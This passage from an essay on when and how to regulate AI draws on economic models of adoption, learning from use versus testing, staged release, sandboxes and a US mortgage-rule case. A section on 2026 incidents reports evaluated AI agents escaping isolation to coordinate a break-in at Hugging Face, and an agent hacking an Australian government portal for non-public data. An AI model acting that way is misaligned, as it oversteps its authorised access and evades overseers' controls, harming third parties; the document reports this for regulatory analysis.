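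More surprisingly, society should adopt the faster-improving technology more slowly after the first two decades. In year 40, the faster technology would add 1.05 to the same sector's output, about four times as much as the slower one, but the expected loss is 1.72, nine times as much. If the sector can't switch back, the damage would grow at 3.8 percent a year, which nearly offsets a discount rate of 4 percent. Such a stream of damage, starting at 1 a year, has a present value of 500, compared with about 71 if it grows at 2.6 percent. Society loses relatively little by waiting, because most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future and society can still have them if it starts later.

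### Why firms adopt too early, and what a regulator could do

Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt a new technology sooner than the planner would. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm counts only the square root of the damage to society, so it treats damage of four times output as if it were twice output. Such a firm would adopt the slower-improving technology in about year 29, while the planner would wait until about year 40.

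A tax on using the new technology could remove the difference. For each sector, the right tax equals the expected loss that the firm would otherwise ignore, μλη(δ − γ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ), where γ is the damage the firm already counts. To set it, the regulator would need to know the potential damage in every sector.

A single tax for all sectors needs less information, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. That is a problem if the most harmful uses are also the most attractive to firms. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media platforms. For such cases they propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage could use the technology freely while the others would have to wait until a set date. They prove that, in their model, some such policy is always better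 than no regulation. They see a similar approach in the EU AI Act's extra duties for "high-risk" uses.

A fixed date works in the model because confidence grows on a known schedule as long as no disaster occurs. If evidence arrived unpredictably, regulators would make better use of it with a speed limit they could adjust.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The result about faster progress requires damage to grow with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage constant in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster progress calls for faster adoption. They defend the original assumption by arguing that many of the feared harms from AI would be worse with more capable systems. Disinformation, for example, does more damage when it is better written. The result also requires the damage to be large. In sectors where it would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster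 progress is again a reason to adopt sooner, although adoption should still be gradual.

Acemoglu and Lensman were less careful about this in their 2023 draft of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, where the abstract states that faster progress calls for slower adoption if damage is proportional to the productivity gains. In the published version they added that the damage must be large, and they moved the case of small damage from an appendix into the main text. They also added "typically" to the claim that adoption should start slowly and accelerate, and reversed an inequality in the supporting result. In the published version, adoption accelerates when the new technology's growth advantage is below a certain limit, not above it as in the draft. The limit rises indefinitely over time, so only the published version implies that adoption eventually accelerates.

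A less discussed assumption is that a sector unable to switch back is stuck forever. In the sector with damage of three times output, the planner should adopt the slower-improving technology in about year 35 and the faster one in about year 48. If the sector could instead escape 50 years after a disaster, the planner should adopt the slower technology in about year 27 and the faster one in about year 18. The surprising result that the faster technology should be adopted later therefore disappears, even though the sector would still be stuck with a harmful technology for 50 years.

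Growth rates are also a problem, because the model only works if the new technology's growth rate is below the discount rate. As growth approaches that rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero. Acemoglu and Lensman took their growth figures from a forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to annual growth. Any figure of 2 points or more would break the condition, so the model excludes slightly more than half of the forecast range.

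In the model, society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognize many potential misuses without widespread adoption. Researchers can study a chatbot in a laboratory, for example. But in the example with slower growth, no sector should adopt the technology for about 18 years, yet the estimated chance of disaster still falls from 20 percent to about 9 percent over that time. Eighteen years without a disaster is weak evidence of safety if nobody was using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach society more or might increase the risk, and they leave both possibilities to later work. The economist Joshua Gans has replied to them on this point.

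Finally, households in the model are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average outcomes. They would accept an even gamble between doubling their consumption and losing all of it. People who dislike risk would presumably be more cautious about a technology that might cause a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman note that Charles Jones, an economist who modelled the choice between faster growth and human extinction, found that the answer depends heavily on attitudes to risk. The planner in their own model is cautious only because some sectors might get stuck with the technology.

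### Which AI harms are permanent

The model best fits uses of AI that become entrenched. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. Schools that adopt them may find it hard to go back, but the rest can still choose, so gradual adoption limits the damage, as it does in the model. However, schools could probably change course within a generation, and if they can, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

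Published model weights are closer to permanent, because nobody can recall them. They also pass the test implied by Gollier and colleagues' argument. A government that learned that a public model could help terrorists build a weapon would want to remove existing copies as well as prevent new releases, but it couldn't recall those copies. The share of the harm that persists despite a late rule could therefore be well above 24 percent, the level at which acting now became the better choice in the two-period example.

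Even so, published weights differ from the technology in Acemoglu and Lensman's model in two ways. First, a downloaded copy doesn't improve by itself, so the damage from any one release may be closer to constant than growing, although users can modify the copy and connect it to better tools. Second, weights can't be published gradually, the way schools can adopt a technology, because anyone can spread a copy once it is public. A regulator who wants a gradual release has to require it before publication, for instance by making developers give a small group of testers access first.

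Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it, could be the most permanent harm. But Acemoglu and Lensman's model describes it poorly. In the model, a disaster can harm only the sectors that use the technology, whereas a system that escaped from one laboratory might harm everyone. The chance of losing control also depends on what developers build, which makes it more like the avoidable catastrophe in Narain and Fisher's work. And a decade without an accident is weaker evidence about the next generation of systems if they are much more capable than earlier ones. All three differences favour acting earlier than in Acemoglu and Lensman's results, provided that the rule would reduce the risk.

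Many other AI harms are easier to reverse. A bank can switch off a lending model that discriminates by race, and a court can order the bank to compensate the applicants it turned down, though money won't always make up for a lost home. A company can repair its software after an AI-assisted cyberattack, but it can't make stolen data private again. When a later rule would stop most of the harm, the case for acting early depends on how much harm people would suffer before the rule took effect.

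## What a delay teaches, and what only use teaches

A legislature gains from waiting only if it learns something in the meantime. In the two-period example it learned the truth because time passed, and Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about AI in the same way. This is *learning by waiting*, in which information about a technology arrives with time, however little people use it. In *learning by doing*, information arrives only when people use the technology, and faster the more they use it.

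Regulators can learn about some harms before a technology is released, but about others only once people use it. Chemists can find out that a food dye is toxic before anyone eats it, but nobody can find out in a laboratory how students' writing will change once most of them rely on chatbots. Gans (2024) argued in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the case for slowing AI down depends heavily on which kind of learning regulators can count on.

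His model is about how fast to adopt AI, but it applies directly to when to regulate AI, because strict early limits slow adoption. If people learn only from use, those limits also cut off the evidence that would show whether they were necessary.

### When use can be reversed

In Gans's model, a planner chooses how much of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit of *b* per period. AI is harmful with probability μ, in which case full adoption also does damage of *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner discounts second-period payoffs by a factor of δ. (Acemoglu and Lensman used δ for damage.) If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner gets a clear warning before the second period equals the share of the economy that adopted it in the first, so adoption in a quarter of the economy gives a 25 percent chance of detecting the harm.

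Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 3 and δ is 0.9. A planner who can't learn anything expects a payoff of 1 − 3μ per period from full adoption, so she should adopt AI only if μ is below 0.33.

Now suppose she can learn from use and can withdraw AI if it turns out to be harmful. Full adoption in the first period reveals the truth, so in the second period she keeps AI only if it is harmless. Her expected payoff is

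*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*,

which is positive if μ is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), or 1.9/3.9. The limit therefore rises from 0.33 to 0.49. If μ is 0.40, for example, she expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.54 in the second. She should adopt a technology that she expects to do more harm than good at first, because the loss buys information worth more than it costs.

Because of an algebra slip, Gans's conference draft gives this limit with a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise it to 0.90. At 0.90, the planner would lose 1.7 in the first period and could expect to gain only 0.09 in the second. The slip doesn't affect his main conclusion that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. He repeats this conclusion in the version published in 2025 under the same title.

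*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for general readers, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, but Gans's model gives little support to small ones. If μ is 0.40 and a quarter of the economy adopts AI without any sign of harm, μ falls only to 0.33, so the planner is still at best indifferent about going further. A trial must cover more than about 35 percent of the economy to be better than no trial. This follows from Gans's assumption that the chance of a warning rises in proportion to use. If the first few users reveal much more than later ones, small trials can be worthwhile.

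### When use can't be reversed

If adoption is irreversible, the planner can still expand AI in the second period, but she can't withdraw it from the sectors that already have it. Suppose that a share *x* of the economy adopts AI in the first period and that she extends it to everyone unless she gets a warning. Her expected payoff is

(*b* − μ*d*)*x* + δ[(*b* − μ*d*) + μ(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*)].

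The last term is the value of learning. It contains *x*, the chance of a warning if AI is harmful, multiplied by 1 − *x*, the share of the economy that a warning can still protect. Wider adoption makes a warning more likely but leaves fewer people to benefit from it. The payoff is highest when

*x* = [*b* − μ*d* + δμ(*d* − *b*)] / [2δμ(*d* − *b*)],

as long as this gives a share between 0 and 1.

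With the same numbers as before, full adoption is right only if μ is below about 0.21. If μ is 0.30, the best share is 0.64/1.08, or about 59 percent. The planner would choose full adoption at that value if she couldn't learn, so the prospect of learning makes her more cautious.

Learning from use can also lead a pessimistic planner to adopt more AI. If μ is 0.35, a planner who can't learn should adopt nothing, but one who learns from use should adopt AI in about 46 percent of the economy. Above about 0.375, the information is no longer worth the damage, and the best share drops to zero.

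Gans mostly has in mind harms that grow with use, such as misinformation and job losses. The large first steps are not advice about loss of control, because keeping AI out of 41 percent of the economy would not protect that 41 percent from it.

### How good tests have to be

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which researchers look for harm without releasing the technology. If AI is harmful, they discover the harm with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on how many people use it. The table shows what the planner can expect when μ is 0.30 and adoption is irreversible.

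| First-period choice | Source of information | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No adoption | Use only | 0.09 |
| Full adoption | Use only | 0.19 |
| 59 percent adoption | Use only | 0.28 |
| No adoption | Tests with a 50 percent chance of finding the harm | 0.36 |

Waiting is the worst choice if people can learn about the harm only by using the technology. It beats the 59 percent rollout once researchers have more than about a 35 percent chance of finding the harm during the delay, and it is the best choice if that chance is 50 percent.

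Tests have to be much better to justify waiting when adoption is reversible. If μ is 0.40, full adoption is worth 0.34, and waiting is worth more only if tests have at least a 72 percent chance of finding the harm. A pause on easily reversed uses of AI, such as customer-service chatbots, is therefore hard to defend unless researchers expect the pause to teach them most of what matters. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, makes a similar point about the six-month pause that AI researchers and others called for in 2023.

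In practice, regulators can learn from both tests and use. If tests have a 50 percent chance of finding an irreversible harm and μ is 0.30, the best choice is to let about 19 percent of the economy adopt AI while the tests go on. This is worth 0.37, barely more than waiting, so a cautious regulator would lose very little by waiting.

Gans thinks tests work well when the process behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs or building materials. Tests work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A short trial in a school might show that chatbots make students less motivated but miss new ways of learning that develop over several years, and regulators would then delay something useful. A social media algorithm might also look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

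Governments can also reduce the need to learn by limiting the damage in advance, for instance by strengthening cyber-defences. In the reversible case, the planner's gain from learning is proportional to *d* − *b*, so when *b* is 1, cutting the damage *d* from 3 to 2 halves that gain.

### Testing before release

A regulator can get evidence from use without allowing full release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a two-step policy. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system to everyone or must test it on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator either approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it.

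The right number of testers depends on how quickly a test produces information. In the model, a test on *m* people produces information with probability (*m*/κ)^α, where κ is the number of testers that guarantees a result. Because α is less than 1, the first testers add the most to that probability. If α were ½ in Gans's reversible example, and full adoption still guaranteed a result, a trial would need to cover only about 7 percent of the economy to break even, instead of 35 percent.

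The best number of testers is κ(αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ, the number that would guarantee useful information. *N* is the population, and Λ is the expected later gain per person from having the information, divided by the expected net harm from each extra tester. If *N* is 100 million, κ is 10 million, α is ½ and Λ is 0.05, the regulator should allow 625,000 testers, who have a 25 percent chance of producing useful information. A developer who thinks Λ is 0.1 would choose 2.5 million.

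Developers in the model test voluntarily, but on too many people, because they ignore most of the harm to others and consider it less likely than society does. Guerreiro and colleagues see Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of voluntary testing. They recall that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society.

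Guerreiro and colleagues show why two remedies economists often prefer, taxing harm and making firms pay for it afterwards, may not work here. A developer that is certain its system is safe expects never to pay for harm, so the threat of liability doesn't change its decision. An upfront tax could correct for this optimism only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

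*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. Gans also assumes that people learn about harm only through use, but in his model developers and society agree on the odds of harm. Which result applies to AI depends largely on whether developers are overconfident. Surveys and public arguments show that people disagree about AI risk, but they can't show who is right. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by society's beliefs, so the regulator's estimate is correct by assumption in their model, but a real regulator who was too pessimistic would withdraw useful systems.

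They also treat irreversible release as a case in which the future has no weight, so a test has no value and the regulator should allow any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harm. That seems too strong, because in Gans's model an irreversible trial is still useful: it can protect everyone who wasn't in it. Their version fits published model weights, where one release reaches everybody, better than it fits a school system that tries chatbots in one district.

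### What sandboxes have measured

A regulatory sandbox lets firms try a new product on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority pioneered the idea for financial technology, and more than 50 countries have since copied it. Guerreiro and colleagues treat sandboxes as a working example of their policy and write that sandboxes reveal risks to consumers and the financial system before products reach the wider market.

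The evidence they cite measures how sandboxes benefit firms. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) estimates the UK sandbox's effect on firms by comparing firms that entered at different times. After entering, firms raised 15 percent more capital, and their probability of raising any capital increased by 50 percent. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. An earlier version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), describes sandboxes as a way to encourage innovation while staying alert to new risks, but the study tests only whether they encourage innovation.

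*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also found benefits to the wider fintech industry, but it did not measure what the regulator learned either.

More funding might be an indirect sign of learning if investors trust a firm more after a regulator has examined it, but investors might also like the firm's publicity or its better access to officials. A direct test would compare regulators with and without sandboxes to see whether those with sandboxes found harmful products sooner, or changed more of their rules because of what they saw. Until someone does this, the UK results are a reason to expect AI sandboxes to help start-ups, but very little evidence on whether they would help lawmakers write better rules.

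### What the 2026 incidents taught regulators

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the developers' version of learning by doing in a 2025 interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote. He said the risks were real and the only way to address them was "to ship product and learn". Yet two of the most informative incidents of 2026 came from OpenAI's internal training and testing.

In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), although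 OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

A regulator could learn from this incident that isolation between agents may fail, and that agents together can do things that none could do alone. An ordinary test score for a single agent would show neither. But the incident also undermines the assumption in Gans's model that the only drawback of laboratory learning is the time it takes, because a test led to a real attack on Hugging Face. Rules that apply only once a product is on the market would come too late to prevent this kind of harm.

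Outsiders learned different things depending on who investigated. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and published an account of how the agents had reasoned. OpenAI published its own technical report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contained essentially none of the agents' reasoning in their own words. Mowshowitz often criticizes AI companies, but the complaint matters for regulation. Officials can require better barriers knowing only that an attack happened. If they also know why the agents attacked, they can ask developers to change how they train and test agents.

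The break-in also prompted OpenAI to review its past training and evaluation runs, and the review found that an agent had earlier entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked the portal of another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

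The breach happened on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12 but did not email Services Australia until September 10. The email went to an inbox for public tips, and staff first saw it the next day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, about 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before the agency did, and the last nine passed within the government.

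OpenAI had planned to send a detailed account once it finished its investigation, and later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A three-month delay makes little difference to a legislature that will take a year to pass a bill, but it matters more to the agency. Until the email, its staff had no warning from OpenAI that they needed to fix the weakness in the portal, and they confirmed it only on September 15.

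After receiving the information, the government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Information Age reports that the incident strengthened the case for an AI safety law that ministers want to introduce in 2027. In Gans's terms, the planner received a warning and responded, but only because a company looked through its records and then chose to write to the government.

Gans assumes that every warning reaches the planner. If only half do, the limit for adopting a reversible technology falls from 0.49 to 0.40. If none do, it falls to 0.33, the same as without learning. For an irreversible technology with μ at 0.30, the value of the best rollout falls from 0.28 to 0.22 if half the warnings are lost.

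Regulators can also read too much into an absence of reported harm. After a 59 percent rollout without a warning, a planner who believes she would have heard of any detected harm lowers her estimate of μ from 30 percent to 15 percent. If she would actually hear of only half of detected harms, she should lower it only to 23 percent. Similarly, a developer with no published incidents isn't necessarily safer than OpenAI, because that developer may not have searched its records.

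Regulators also can't tell from the two incidents how often similar ones happen. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, but the number of incidents it found gives a reliable rate only if the review would have caught nearly all that occurred. Evidence on scams and other harms from products already in use has the same limitation.

Underreporting also weakens the case for delaying a rule. If a year of use has an 80 percent chance of revealing a serious harm to the developer, but the developer reports only half of what it finds, lawmakers have a 40 percent chance of hearing about it. That is below the 52 percent needed to justify waiting in the two-period example, even before considering whether lawmakers have the votes to act.

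An approval system doesn't solve this by itself. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, everyone sees the test results, but a real developer that stands to lose its product has a reason to withhold bad ones. The two-step policy can work as they describe only if someone other than the developer can see the test records.

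## How an unsettled rule delays investment: US mortgage lending, 2011–2013

In the two-period example, waiting stopped being worthwhile once regulatory uncertainty cost more than 13 percent of what the rule itself would cost. Whether a real delay costs that much depends on what firms do while they wait. The theory is well developed, but the evidence is thinner because economists can seldom separate doubt about one rule from a firm's other worries. In one attempt, researchers studied US banks between 2011 and 2013, when regulators had proposed a mortgage rule but left out its most important number.

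### Why a firm waits

Suppose a firm can spend 100, none of it recoverable, on a product whose market will last five years. The product will earn 40 a year under a light rule and 10 a year under a strict one. The two rules are equally likely, and the firm will find out in a year which one applies. For simplicity, money next year is worth as much as money today.

If the firm invests now, it can expect to earn 25 a year for five years, or 125 in total, so the project is worth 25 after paying the cost. If it waits, it loses the first year's earnings but can drop the project if the rule turns out to be strict. Under a light rule, it would earn 160 over the remaining four years, or 60 after paying the cost. The chance of a light rule is even, so waiting is worth 30. The firm should therefore wait, even though the project is profitable on average.

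Suppose instead that lawmakers adopt a moderate rule today, under which the product is certain to earn 25 a year. Investing now would still earn 25 more than it costs. Waiting a year would reduce total earnings to 100, just enough to cover the cost, so the firm should invest now. Average earnings are the same in both cases, so only uncertainty makes the firm wait in the first.

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, pointed out in 1983 that bad outcomes matter far more than good ones to a firm in this position. If the firm waits, it can avoid investing under a strict rule, and it loses only the first year's earnings if the rule is light. In the example, the firm would invest at once if the product's yearly earnings under the strict rule rose from 10 to more than 12, but earnings under the light rule would have to rise from 40 to more than 50 to have the same effect. A regulator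 who can't settle a rule yet may therefore encourage investment by ruling out the harshest version.

Dani Rodrik applied similar reasoning in 1991 to developing countries, where firms often doubted that economic reforms would last. He argued that even moderate uncertainty about policy can act like a hefty tax on investment. In the example the tax is small, since a payment of 5 would make investing now as attractive as waiting.

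But the uncertainty costs the firm more than 5. If it had known the rule from the start, it would have made 100 under the light rule and avoided the project under the strict one, for an average of 50. Waiting is worth 30, so the year of uncertainty costs the firm 20, which is the figure a lawmaker should count against delay. The 100 that the firm doesn't invest this year greatly overstates the loss, because the firm may invest it next year or be right not to invest it.

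### When firms hurry instead

*Wait-and-See* (Stokey, 2016) models firms that expect a one-time change in tax policy but don't know what it will be. The firms stop investing for a while, then carry out the postponed projects once the government decides, which produces a temporary boom. A study covering only the months of uncertainty would miss the boom and exaggerate the damage.

In slides for a 2013 lecture, *Investment options*, Stokey gave two conditions for this behaviour. The firm must expect useful information fairly soon, and no rival must be able to take the project while it waits. In the example, the firm should invest now if it has more than a one-in-six chance of losing the project to a rival during the year. It should also invest now if it knows the decision will take two years, because waiting that long is worth only 10.

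But suppose the regulator promises a decision in one year and then postpones it by another year. With four years of the market left, investing is worth nothing on average and waiting is worth 10, so the firm waits again. If the firm had known about the two-year delay at the start, it would have invested and expected to make 25. Regulators who keep promising a decision next year may therefore hold back more investment than regulators who say at the start that they need two years.

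Uncertainty can also speed up investment. Hassett and Metcalf (1999), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, compared uncertainty about something that fluctuates continuously, as prices do, with uncertainty about tax policy that changes in sudden jumps. They found that when policy changes in jumps, more uncertainty can shorten the time before a firm invests. For example, a firm that expects a tax credit to end has reason to invest while it can still claim the credit. A rule that exempts existing projects has a similar effect. If the firm in the example could permanently secure 40 a year by starting now, investing would be worth 100 and it would have no reason to wait.

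### A mortgage rule without its main number

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that a borrower can repay. A lender that breaks this duty may owe damages, and the borrower can cite the violation to fight foreclosure at any time during the loan. Congress gave lenders some legal protection for "qualified mortgages" but left much of the definition to regulators.

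In May 2011 the Federal Reserve's *Regulation Z; Truth in Lending* (2011) proposed two versions of a rule on qualified mortgages. One would have created a safe harbour, preventing borrowers with these mortgages from disputing that the lender had met its duty. The other would have let borrowers dispute this, and would also have required lenders to consider either the income a borrower had left after paying debts or the debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments.

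Neither version contained a maximum debt-to-income ratio. The Federal Reserve worried that a limit would make credit harder to get without enough benefit. In its data, about 23 percent of borrowers had ratios above 45 percent, a typical maximum for loans that staff assessed by hand, and the proportion was higher in poor areas and in expensive ones. The Federal Reserve would also have had to define income and debt precisely. It conceded that lenders, and ultimately consumers, might benefit from the certainty of a numerical limit, and asked for comments on whether to set one.

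A new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), took over the rule that July and later reopened the comment period to ask about new data. The CFPB's *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Standards under the Truth in Lending Act* (2013) set a limit of 43 percent in January 2013, 20 months after the proposal. It gave lenders another year to prepare and a safe harbour for all but higher-priced loans.

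Lenders had expected a limit between 36 percent, which regulators had proposed for a related rule, and 43 percent, the standard at the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages. Loans with ratios from 37 to 43 percent were therefore most in doubt.

### Measuring uncertainty from banks' letters

In the 2015 draft paper *Lending on hold*, Federal Reserve economists Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino asked whether banks that were more uncertain about the rule lent less. They searched more than 2,500 comment letters from banks and credit unions for words on two standard lists, one for uncertainty and one for negativity. A bank's score was the share of words in its letter that were on these lists, which averaged about 3 percent. Banks that sent no letter scored zero.

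Counting negative words is a problem because a bank that knew exactly what it disliked about the proposal could score as highly as one that was unsure what was coming. Gissler and colleagues included them because banks often repeated phrases from the proposal, which could distort a count of uncertainty words alone. The draft's summary statistics also contain only 16 bank scores, far fewer than the number of letters, so the main comparison is largely between a few mostly large banks that wrote letters and many banks that didn't.

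Gissler and colleagues compared each bank's monthly lending during the 20 months with its lending before and after, allowing for conditions that affected all banks at once. The table shows how much less a bank lent, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of extra uncertainty.

| Borrower's debt-to-income ratio | Dollars lent, all banks | Number of loans, all banks | Number of loans, banks that sent letters |
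|---|---|---|---|
| Below 21% | 0.31 | 1.07 | 0.19 |
| 21–28% | 0.43 | 1.64 | 0.21 |
| 29–36% | 0.47 | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| 37–43% | 0.52 | 1.57 | 0.15 |
| 44–50% | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

These are differences between banks. Total lending grew in almost every group while the rule was unsettled, so the uncertainty at most slowed a recovery.

If doubt about the limit caused the cuts, they should be largest in the 37–43 percent group. That group had the largest cut in dollars lent but not in number of loans, and among the banks that sent letters it had the smallest cut. More uncertain banks also lent less to people with ratios below 21 percent, whose loans any limit under discussion would have allowed.

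Uncertainty about another part of the rule may explain this pattern. Gissler and colleagues found that the terms most closely associated with uncertainty words in the banks' letters were "proof", "presumption" and "rebuttable", ahead of every term for the debt-to-income ratio. These words concern whether a borrower could challenge a qualified mortgage in court. The 2011 proposal also left that question open, and it mattered for every loan.

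### The lawsuit test

A bank that was nervous about the rule may have lent less because it was also nervous about the economy. To separate the two effects, Gissler and colleagues counted the lawsuits each bank had faced under the Truth in Lending Act, the main US law on disclosing credit terms. They included only lawsuits that had ended by 2004, before the boom in risky mortgages. They reasoned that banks that had been sued more would care more about the legal protection in the new rule.

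They used the lawsuits to predict each bank's uncertainty score. Among banks that sent letters, each additional lawsuit was associated with an increase of about 1.8 percentage points in the share of uncertain or negative words. They then tested whether the predicted scores, rather than the actual ones, explained lending. This method, called instrumental variables, removes the effect of general nervousness if the old lawsuits are unrelated to that nervousness.

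With this method, the estimated cut in dollars lent to the 37–43 percent group almost doubled, and the cut for borrowers below 21 percent was no longer statistically significant. Both changes are consistent with banks being unsure about the limit. But the largest cut was now in the 21–28 percent group, which no expected limit would have excluded.

The test is also valid only if old lawsuits affected lending in 2011 and 2012 solely through uncertainty about the rule. That is doubtful, because large banks attract more lawsuits and had other reasons to be careful after the crisis. Gissler and colleagues showed that a bank's number of lawsuits was unrelated to its lending growth between 2004 and 2006, but the market was very different then. A bank with a long history of lawsuits would also have had more to fear from a strict rule, even if it had known every detail in advance.

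The draft of *Lending on hold* concluded that banks had cut lending in response to prolonged uncertainty. The published version (Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino 2016) describes a correlation and offers "suggestive evidence". It also discusses other explanations, including general economic uncertainty and "putbacks", in which the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made banks take back faulty loans. The published wording is much closer to what the evidence can support.

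### How far the mix of loans changed

The draft's introduction gives the fall in the share of loans in the 37–43 percent group as "6 percent", while a later section gives it as a third. The first figure probably means 6 percentage points, which would be a third if the group started at 18 percent of all loans, and the shares in the draft's graph are roughly that size. The share of loans below 21 percent rose by 12, presumably also percentage points, and both changes reversed after the final rule.

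For each standard deviation of extra uncertainty, an individual bank's ratio of 37–43 percent loans to loans below 21 percent fell by 31 percent across all banks, and by 20 percent among those that sent letters. But the share of 37–43 percent loans in a bank's total lending did not fall by a statistically significant amount, so the ratio fell largely because safer loans held up better.

Interest rates may account for much of the national change. The average rate on a 30-year mortgage fell from about 4.6 percent in May 2011 to about 3.4 percent at the end of 2012, then rose again during 2013. That drop cut the monthly payment on a new loan of a given size by about 13 percent, which would lower a borrower's debt-to-income ratio even if no bank changed its standards. Rate changes are less likely to distort the comparison between banks, since all of them faced similar rates in any given month.

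### Waiting for the rule or preparing for it

Banks may also have expected a strict rule and adapted early. Gissler and colleagues partly support this reading. They noticed that the mix of loans began to change as soon as the Federal Reserve published its proposal, and suggested that banks acted quickly because it was expensive to change the models and computer systems they used to assess borrowers. Under the theory of waiting, a sunk cost of that kind is a reason to do nothing until the limit is known, so a bank that pays it early is preparing for the rule rather than waiting.

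Uncertainty and preparation for a strict rule could each explain the reversal in 2013. The final limit of 43 percent was the most generous that lenders had expected, so banks that had been waiting and banks that had prepared for 36 percent would both have lent more once it was announced. Loans above 43 percent are a better test, since a bank preparing for a strict rule should cut those the most. Across all banks, the more uncertain ones cut these loans less than loans in the 37–43 percent group, which favours uncertainty as the explanation. But among the banks that sent letters, the more uncertain ones cut loans above 43 percent slightly more than those in the 37–43 percent group.

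It is also unclear what banks gained by holding back. The final rule exempted all applications received before January 10, 2014, so no loan from 2011 or 2012 could violate it. By Hassett and Metcalf's reasoning, banks might have hurried to make risky loans while they could. Gissler and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but suggest that banks may have feared being unable to sell such loans later. A bank also cannot postpone a mortgage the way a firm can postpone building a factory, because a borrower it turns away may go to a competitor.

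Once the rule took effect, most lending hardly changed. Bhutta and Ringo (2015), in *Effects of the Ability to Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rules on the Mortgage Market*, compared applications from just before and just after the start date. They found no sudden change in the share of loans with high debt-to-income ratios, though they could measure those ratios only roughly. This may be because credit was already tight and the CFPB had temporarily exempted loans that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or certain federal agencies would accept. The result would also make sense if banks had already adapted, but the other explanations are simpler.

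DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2019), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, estimated that the limit eliminated 15 percent of the loans it applied to and reduced borrowing for 20 percent of the remaining borrowers. A settled rule can thus reduce lending too, and a lawmaker shouldn't attribute that reduction to uncertainty.

Congress wanted lending to be less risky. If banks turned away people who would have lost their homes, some of the drop in lending in 2011 and 2012 was a benefit. That benefit was probably small. Gissler and colleagues note that credit scores predict default reliably but debt-to-income ratios do not. Rice Business' *How a Rule to Protect Consumers Reduced Access to Credit*, a summary of research by DeFusco and colleagues, reports that the rule reduced access to credit without reducing defaults. The CFPB also eventually decided that loans in the 37–43 percent group could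 qualify.

The CFPB's *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020) replaced the limit with a test based on a loan's price. In hindsight, the Federal Reserve's original reluctance to choose a number looks reasonable, and the 20 months of further study don't seem to have produced a good one.

### Stronger evidence on the size of the effect

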